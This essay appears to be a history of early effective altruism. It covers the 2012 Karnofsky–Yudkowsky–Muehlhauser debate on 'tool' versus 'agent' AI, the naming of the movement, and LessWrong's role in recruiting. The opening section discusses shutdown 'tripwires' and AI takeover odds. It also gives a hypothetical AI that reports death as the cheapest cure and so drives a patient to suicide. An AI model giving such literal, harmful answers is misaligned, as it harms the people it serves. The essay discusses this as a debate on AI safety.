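Karnofsky thought advanced AI would be safer as what he called a tool than as an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software ran as a tool, so advanced AI probably could too. Researchers could then use it to test ideas about safety before they let any machine act for itself. He thought the institute might be making extinction more likely by encouraging people to build Friendly agents.

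Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess computer can advise moving a pawn, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check its explanation. Programmers could reward the AI for accurate predictions that people understand, but this can also go wrong. In an example from a LessWrong user, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

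Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. Stability control in cars doesn't, and neither do high-frequency trading programs. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that a team that ignored ordinary caution to get ahead would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop it.

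But people can turn a tool into an agent without being reckless. A systems administrator on LessWrong described doing this routinely. Once a program answered a question reliably, the administrator let it act on the answer with as little human input as possible.

Karnofsky made his proposal more specific with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. He suggested that programmers could have it print its best plan, then examine the likely effects and adjust its goal until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can aim only at patterns in its own sensory data, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal in the outside world. He added that its internal model of that world might be unreadable. These were real obstacles to building a tool, but anyone building an agent would have to overcome them too. Yudkowsky said elsewhere that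 he didn't completely deny a difference in safety between the two, but that it was much smaller than the word "tool" suggested.

### Was the work too early, and was this the right organisation?

Karnofsky thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that more limited AI might change the world first, which would make any theory from 2012 out of date. He had raised this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In their published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Tallinn suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so far ahead, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work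 to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Muehlhauser replied that the institute wasn't relying on one design. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but wouldn't necessarily do what people wanted, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome, so experts should start it now. His argument didn't require an AI that suddenly made itself more intelligent. If computers were already powerful enough when someone wrote the right program, he said, people could go from one AI to ten billion by copying it.

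This case is stronger than the narrow one Karnofsky had attacked, but it makes the organisation harder to hold accountable. Karnofsky answered that a donor can check whether an organisation has produced a particular theory, but if it promises to do whatever reduces the risk from AI, the donor has to trust its people. He didn't see enough reason to trust these people.

The institute claimed unusual insight into rationality, but Karnofsky saw no impressive achievements to support this. He had read most of Yudkowsky's posts on the subject and enjoyed them, but compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't prove that the author can play. Prominent supporters such as the investor Peter Thiel hadn't publicly endorsed the institute's specific views. Staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803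 to theft, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this, including that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its leaders had often overestimated their own rationality. He said the institute had won court judgments against the two former employees who stole the money, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. When he took over and called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

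But he defended the time spent on LessWrong, arguing that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a community to find either. If so, the blog was part of how the institute meant to pay for its research, which fits what its staff had written about LessWrong in 2009.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagreed more about where donors' money should go than about whether existential risk deserved any. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. In the same essay, he called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might cause extinction, a "relatively high-potential cause", and said GiveWell Labs planned to investigate it. Muehlhauser thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, and that improvements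 cost money.

### How Karnofsky and his funder changed

By the 2014 conversation, Karnofsky was looking into several of these risks but still saw little use in separating extinction from other global disasters. He said economic progress was recent and poorly understood, so any catastrophe big enough to interrupt it might stop humanity from ever reaching the stars. Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90 percent chance of doing this is ninety times worse than one with a 1 percent chance. He also expected the decisive events to come from something new, such as self-improving AI, while Karnofsky mostly expected current trends to continue.

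GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 (now Coefficient Giving). According to the EA Forum, it increasingly funded work on existential risk from about that time. Karnofsky's view of AI also changed. In late 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was sure the chance of an AI takeover was below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

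Yudkowsky thought this was too little and too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argued that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had directed its money as if advanced AI was probably at least 30 years away and had less than a 10 percent chance of ruining the world. He also blamed effective altruists in Oxford for promoting such views, and asked readers for evidence against his account.

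In the LessWrong replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalled that many of the funder's staff had expected AI sooner and considered it more dangerous than Yudkowsky supposed, and that most of the money for AI safety was for those scenarios. One person replied with the results of a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the typical participant expected human-level AI by 2034. These recollections come from people with reputations at stake, and private forecasts don't show who controlled the money, which was what Yudkowsky had asked. Still, the complaint was that a major funder had underestimated AI risk, whereas in 2012 the Singularity Institute had been trying to persuade Karnofsky to fund the work at all.

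### Was existential risk there from the start?

Some of the movement's early members already cared most about existential risk. In *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, MacAskill (2012) reported on LessWrong the results of a preliminary survey of 26 members of 80,000 Hours. About nine of them (34 percent) planned to donate to reducing existential risk, and about sixteen (61 percent) to reducing global poverty. The sample is tiny and the survey covered only intentions, but 80,000 Hours grew out of a society devoted to fighting poverty.

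MacAskill's own views were clearer in the comments. A reader worried that saving people's lives would lead them to eat more meat, causing more animals to suffer. MacAskill, citing "Astronomical Waste", replied that the main benefit of saving a life was that it slightly sped up technological progress, which would matter enormously at the end of civilisation, when there would be far more people. He suggested that if the benefit to the person was *N*, the harm to animals might be 10*N* and the benefit from faster progress 1,000*N*. He ended by saying that if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it matters far more than relieving poverty. Another reader called the reasoning about progress "purely speculative", and the multiples were only guesses.

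In the first survey of the wider movement, in 2014, 71 percent of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54 percent chose at least one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future, according to the EA Forum. Respondents could choose several causes, so these figures don't show that support for long-term causes had grown since 2012, but they do show that such causes were already popular.

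In a 2023 comment on Kaufman's history, Muehlhauser called the story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" mostly wrong. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a major priority, and he remembered it as one of the movement's main themes at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit and probably for some years before. As the former head of the institute, he had reason to remember it that way, but the 2012 figures support him. Another commenter replied that nobody denied the early interest, and that people were concerned about how dominant longtermism had become. Before 2014 GiveWell funded only global health and development, and by 2022 about 34 percent of the movement's funding went to long-term causes and existential risk.

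Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023) argues that the movement presented a public message about poverty and evidence while its core members had other priorities. MacAskill's comment fits this quite well, since Giving What We Can was still asking the public to give to the poor. An anonymous commenter under Kaufman's post also couldn't remember MacAskill mentioning longtermism in *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 introduction to the movement. But MacAskill and Karnofsky had both discussed existential risk on a public website, and MacAskill had included the 34 percent in an appeal for donations. LessWrong readers could have known about these priorities, though someone who had only heard of Giving What We Can probably wouldn't have.

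Many people also seem to have changed their minds after they joined. Kaufman suspected that they had always thought future people mattered but only later saw practical ways to help them, though he admitted he might be generalising from his own case. In the 2019 survey, 22 percent of respondents said they had switched to long-term causes or existential risk since joining the movement.

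## Who joined the groups together, and how much credit is LessWrong's?

Karnofsky and MacAskill both took their arguments to LessWrong, though neither had started there. A comment Karnofsky left under Alexander's charity essay at the end of 2010 gives some idea of how the groups had met.

### People with a foot in two groups

Karnofsky introduced himself as "a frequent Less Wrong reader". He thought Charity Navigator was better known than GiveWell overall, but that GiveWell had the higher profile on LessWrong. He credited this to Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Sinick (under his username) and Razib Khan, who wrote for the science blog Gene Expression. Vassar and Salamon, who were both part of the Singularity Institute, were recommending GiveWell even though it didn't recommend the institute.

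Ideas also went from LessWrong to GiveWell. Karnofsky's comment links to a March 2010 GiveWell blog post about "purchasing warm fuzzies", a phrase Yudkowsky had used in April 2009.

In a 2016 talk on the EA Forum, Ord instead says he was the one "responsible for telling them about GiveWell", meaning the people around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He was well placed to do so because he worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which sponsored both blogs. He may well have told some of them, but Shulman was already commenting on GiveWell's blog on 31 December 2007, more than a year before LessWrong opened, so they probably learned about GiveWell in more than one way.

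Ord formed his own views without LessWrong. He traces his pledge to a 2005 Oxford exam essay on whether we should give up a luxury whenever that would save a life. He read Singer and the philosopher Peter Unger for it. He also found the case for worrying about human extinction in the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, by his doctoral supervisor Derek Parfit. When Ord met MacAskill in a college graveyard in 2009, they talked for five hours. Existential risk came up, and MacAskill remembers thinking that Ord was "literally insane".

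Sinick came to LessWrong through GiveWell. His college friend Brian Tomasik, who wrote on Felicifia as Alan Dawrst, told him about GiveWell in 2007, but its website had little content and Sinick forgot about it. Dario Amodei, a friend from high school, reminded him of it in 2009. Early the next year Tomasik sent him some of Alexander's LessWrong posts, and in 2012 Sinick joined GiveWell's staff. He met Shulman, Salamon, Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Beckstead through LessWrong, and wasn't sure he would have got to know them otherwise. By his own account, though, he was already interested, and friends had introduced him to both GiveWell and LessWrong.

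In 2010 Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote a guest post for GiveWell about how he had chosen a charity for his latest donation after several long conversations with its staff. The post is good evidence that he had a tie to GiveWell, but it doesn't show one to LessWrong.

Beckstead more clearly belonged to both sides. He knew the LessWrong circle, helped the Oxford groups choose their name in 2011, and in 2013 submitted a doctoral thesis on the "overwhelming importance" of shaping the far future. Muehlhauser brought readers to LessWrong from his earlier blog, Common Sense Atheism. In LessWrong's 2013 survey, 33 people said they had found the site through that blog, more than named any other blog.

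The Oxford groups also went to LessWrong to recruit, evidently expecting to find sympathetic readers there. A 2011 post titled "New website on careers for optimal philanthropy" used the site's own term for effective giving. MacAskill followed in 2012 with his appeal for donations.

### Choosing a name

By the second half of 2011, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours were planning to register as one charity so that they could pay staff. They needed a name for the charity and a word for the people they hoped to attract. MacAskill (2014) reconstructs what happened from old emails in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. People trying to do good effectively were calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders" as a joke. In October 2011, MacAskill complained to colleagues that "do-gooder" was the current term, "and it sucks".

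The organisers listed possible words for each part of the name. One list had nine words for the person, including "altruist", "utilitarian" and "benetarian". Another had nine qualities, from "hardcore" to "evidence-based", and a third had words for a group. The shortlist contained fifteen combinations, such as the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community and the Big Visions Network. They voted on 5 December 2011, and the Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin. MacAskill names seventeen voters but isn't certain his list is complete.

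He had pushed for "effective altruism". Michelle Hutchinson, whom the groups planned to hire as one of their first employees, preferred "rational altruism", and people from Leverage Research, an American group founded that year, preferred "strategic altruism". MacAskill expected the centre to be a legal entity the public would never hear of, but Mark Lee and Geoff Anders of Leverage thought the idea could catch on. MacAskill later admitted they were right.

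The name "effective altruism" took about a year to catch on. Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) lists eight names in use that March, including two that LessWrong favoured, "optimal philanthropy" and "efficient charity". Kaufman leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". In February 2013 he added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism". MacAskill gives much of the credit to a TED talk by Singer, but the video didn't go online until May 2013, so it probably spread a name that members had already adopted.

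The phrase "effective altruism" was older than the vote. In January 2003 someone called Anand created a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in his 2007 post about the oil-soaked birds. One reader thought MacAskill's history was unfair to Yudkowsky's institute. Ord and others at the centre had read LessWrong, so it seemed a stretch to this reader to say that they had even reinvented the term independently.

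Yudkowsky declined the credit, replying that there are "only so many things you can call it" and that he had been surprised to find the phrase in his own post. He thought it would be stranger if Ord had remembered it than if he hadn't. The voting lists support his view, since their nine qualities and nine kinds of person make 81 combinations, and "effective altruist" is one of the more ordinary ones.

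### The High Impact Network and the 2013 summit

In June 2012 Anthis, posting on Felicifia as WeAreNow, announced a network of student groups for the whole movement. *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (WeAreNow, 2012) promised lessons that any bright student could teach without knowing the subject, and chapters at top American colleges from that autumn. Anthis had started the project with Lee, though other people who were around at the time remember it as Lee's. It was eventually named The High Impact Network, or THINK, a name MacAskill had once proposed for the Oxford charity. Within a couple of years it had dissolved into independent student groups.

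Arepo replied first, passing on a worry that "the Less Wrongers dwarf all the other EA groups" and might dominate any shared network, scaring off newcomers who didn't think existential risk was the best cause. WeAreNow answered that this hadn't happened and that many of the members were new to the movement. The thread contains no figures, but nobody in it disputed that LessWrong was the largest group, and Felicifia's users had no obvious reason to exaggerate its size.

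A year later Leverage brought the groups together in person at the first Effective Altruism Summit, which *Timeline of effective altruism* dates to 30 June–6 July 2013. Holly Morgan's *Effective Altruism Summit*, a diary kept for Singer's charity The Life You Can Save, describes sharing a house in the San Francisco Bay Area with 75 other people. Eight groups introduced themselves on the first day: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save, THINK, Effective Animal Activism, Leverage, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on clear thinking. Singer spoke over Skype about building a movement and warned against infighting.

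Peter Thiel, who had funded some of the groups, argued that the world needed new technology more than it needed to spread existing technology. Morgan asked him why technological progress was good at all, given that it had led to factory farming. Karnofsky gave a talk about GiveWell. In the conversation that Muehlhauser and colleagues recorded the following January, Yudkowsky said that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's views on existential risk came from the summit.

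CFAR taught on three of the days. In CFAR's *Helping effective altruists be even more effective*, Anders says he invited it because "rationality is an essential part of effective altruism", and because many of its techniques could make a person at least 10 percent more effective, though he gives no evidence for that figure. For one exercise, participants went to a shopping mall to practise doing things that made them uncomfortable. Morgan spoke to about ten people and lost $80 to salespeople, but came away enthusiastic about the training. The diary also mentions meeting "a lot of people" at the summit who had become interested in effective altruism through LessWrong.

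The week after the summit, Muehlhauser (2013), in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, divided the movement's work into four areas, listed roughly in order of size: reducing poverty, "meta" work such as recruiting and comparing causes, the far future, and animal suffering. He put CFAR under meta work because, he said, it was in practice especially concerned with applying rational thought to altruism. He left out environmentalism because he knew of few people who had looked closely at the other causes and still chosen it.

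Muehlhauser ran MIRI, so he was deciding whether his own organisation belonged in the movement. But he ranked its cause third of four, and groups from all four areas had just taken part in the summit. *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), the LessWrong announcement of Leverage's next summit, said that rationality and existential risk were part of the movement "more than ever".

### Where people first heard of it

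Alexander's annual surveys of LessWrong readers give some idea of how much the two communities overlapped. The 2012 survey, which had 1,195 respondents, had no question about effective altruism, but the median reported donation was $30 a year. In the 2013 survey, 468 of the 1,636 respondents called themselves effective altruists, or 35 percent of those who answered the question.

That was a large group for the movement. In 2014 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were one to two thousand effective altruists in the world. If he was right, LessWrong's 468 made up between about a quarter and a half. Many of the 468 gave little, though. Their average was $2,503 a year, compared with $523 for other readers, but a few big donors pulled it up, and the median among non-students was $50.

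Few people seem to have come to LessWrong from the other groups. In the 2013 survey, only two respondents said GiveWell had referred them to the site, and only two said Felicifia had.

*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese (now Anthis) and colleagues, found that 255 of 813 self-described effective altruists, or 31 percent, had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. Another 119 had heard of it from a friend, 82 from Giving What We Can, 41 from 80,000 Hours and 39 from GiveWell. LessWrong also came first when respondents listed everything that had drawn them further in, with 316 mentions to GiveWell's 267.

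These figures probably overstate LessWrong's role, because the organisers posted the survey there and 288 of the 813 arrived through that link. They failed to get GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism to send it out, partly because they planned poorly. Bernadette Young, a founder of Giving What We Can who gave feedback on the analysis, disagreed that this was the best sampling anyone could manage.

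But the bias would have to be quite large to change the order. Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the centre together account for 132 first contacts. LessWrong's lead over them would disappear only if its recruits were about twice as likely as theirs to take the survey. That's possible, since LessWrong readers were used to long questionnaires. But 80,000 Hours had also surveyed its own members, a group that should lean towards Oxford, and LessWrong still came second, behind the centre.

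### Who should get the credit?

MacAskill told an 80,000 Hours interviewer that the community formed when three movements came together: GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can. Anthis counts four, adding Felicifia. The survey seems to favour MacAskill's version, since only three of the 813 respondents had first heard of the movement through Felicifia. But Felicifia's discussions had largely moved to Facebook by 2014, and the few people it recruited included some who did a great deal for the movement. Ord, MacAskill, Shulman and Tomasik had all been active on Felicifia.

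Ryan Carey ranked the Felicifia forum only third or fourth, even though he had helped set it up. He gave Oxford the largest role because it had built most of the institutions, including Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the centre. Carey thought the rationalists contributed many of the ideas and introduced many of the people, but that organisations such as CFAR mainly served their own community.

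This fits most of the record. The Oxford groups chose the name, employed people and ran the pledge. But it understates LessWrong's role as a meeting place. Karnofsky published his criticism of the Singularity Institute there, and MacAskill looked for donors there. The EA Forum ran on software adapted from LessWrong's when it opened in September 2014. CFAR's three days at the summit were for all attendees.

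Muehlhauser objected when the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote that the movement had grown primarily out of Giving What We Can. He asked whether LessWrong and GiveWell hadn't already been important parts of the community before Giving What We Can existed, with "largely the same ideas and people". He is clearly right about GiveWell, which was more than two years older. LessWrong was only nine months older, and its contest on efficient charity came a year after Giving What We Can launched in Oxford. Yudkowsky's earlier posts on Overcoming Bias support Muehlhauser's case, but Ord had planned his pledge before most of them appeared.

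Not everyone in 2012 thought of LessWrong as part of the movement. In a post that March, Kaufman named six organisations and blogs that belonged to it, including GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. He didn't list LessWrong or the Singularity Institute, although he had been posting on LessWrong for months. He may have been listing only groups concerned with giving and careers.

People have also argued over the word "founder". Carey knew of three people who had called themselves co-founders of effective altruism (MacAskill, Ord and Anthis) and thought the claim was reasonable only for the first two. Even so, he guessed that MacAskill and Ord had done perhaps 20 percent of the work. Anthis, who had stopped using the title by 2020, thinks their share was much lower and points out that dozens of people were working full-time on research and community-building before 2012.

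Carey also suspected that something like the movement would have formed without MacAskill and Ord. Plenty of people were reaching similar ideas on their own. Anthis settled on a "greatest happiness rule" at the age of 12 and, about four years later, learned through a search engine that utilitarianism already existed. Ord similarly thinks GiveWell and Giving What We Can appeared almost as soon as they could have, because good evidence about which aid works dates mostly from the 1990s and scattered enthusiasts couldn't easily find one another before the internet.

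If that's right, the movement could probably have managed without LessWrong too, and some of the 255 would have heard of effective altruism a little later from a friend or from GiveWell. The movement would probably still have taken up existential risk, since Ord had Parfit's book and worked for Bostrom. It is harder to see where else it would have found so many programmers. Almost a third of respondents to LessWrong's 2013 survey worked in practical computing, and neither Oxford's philosophers nor GiveWell's donors had an obvious way of reaching them.
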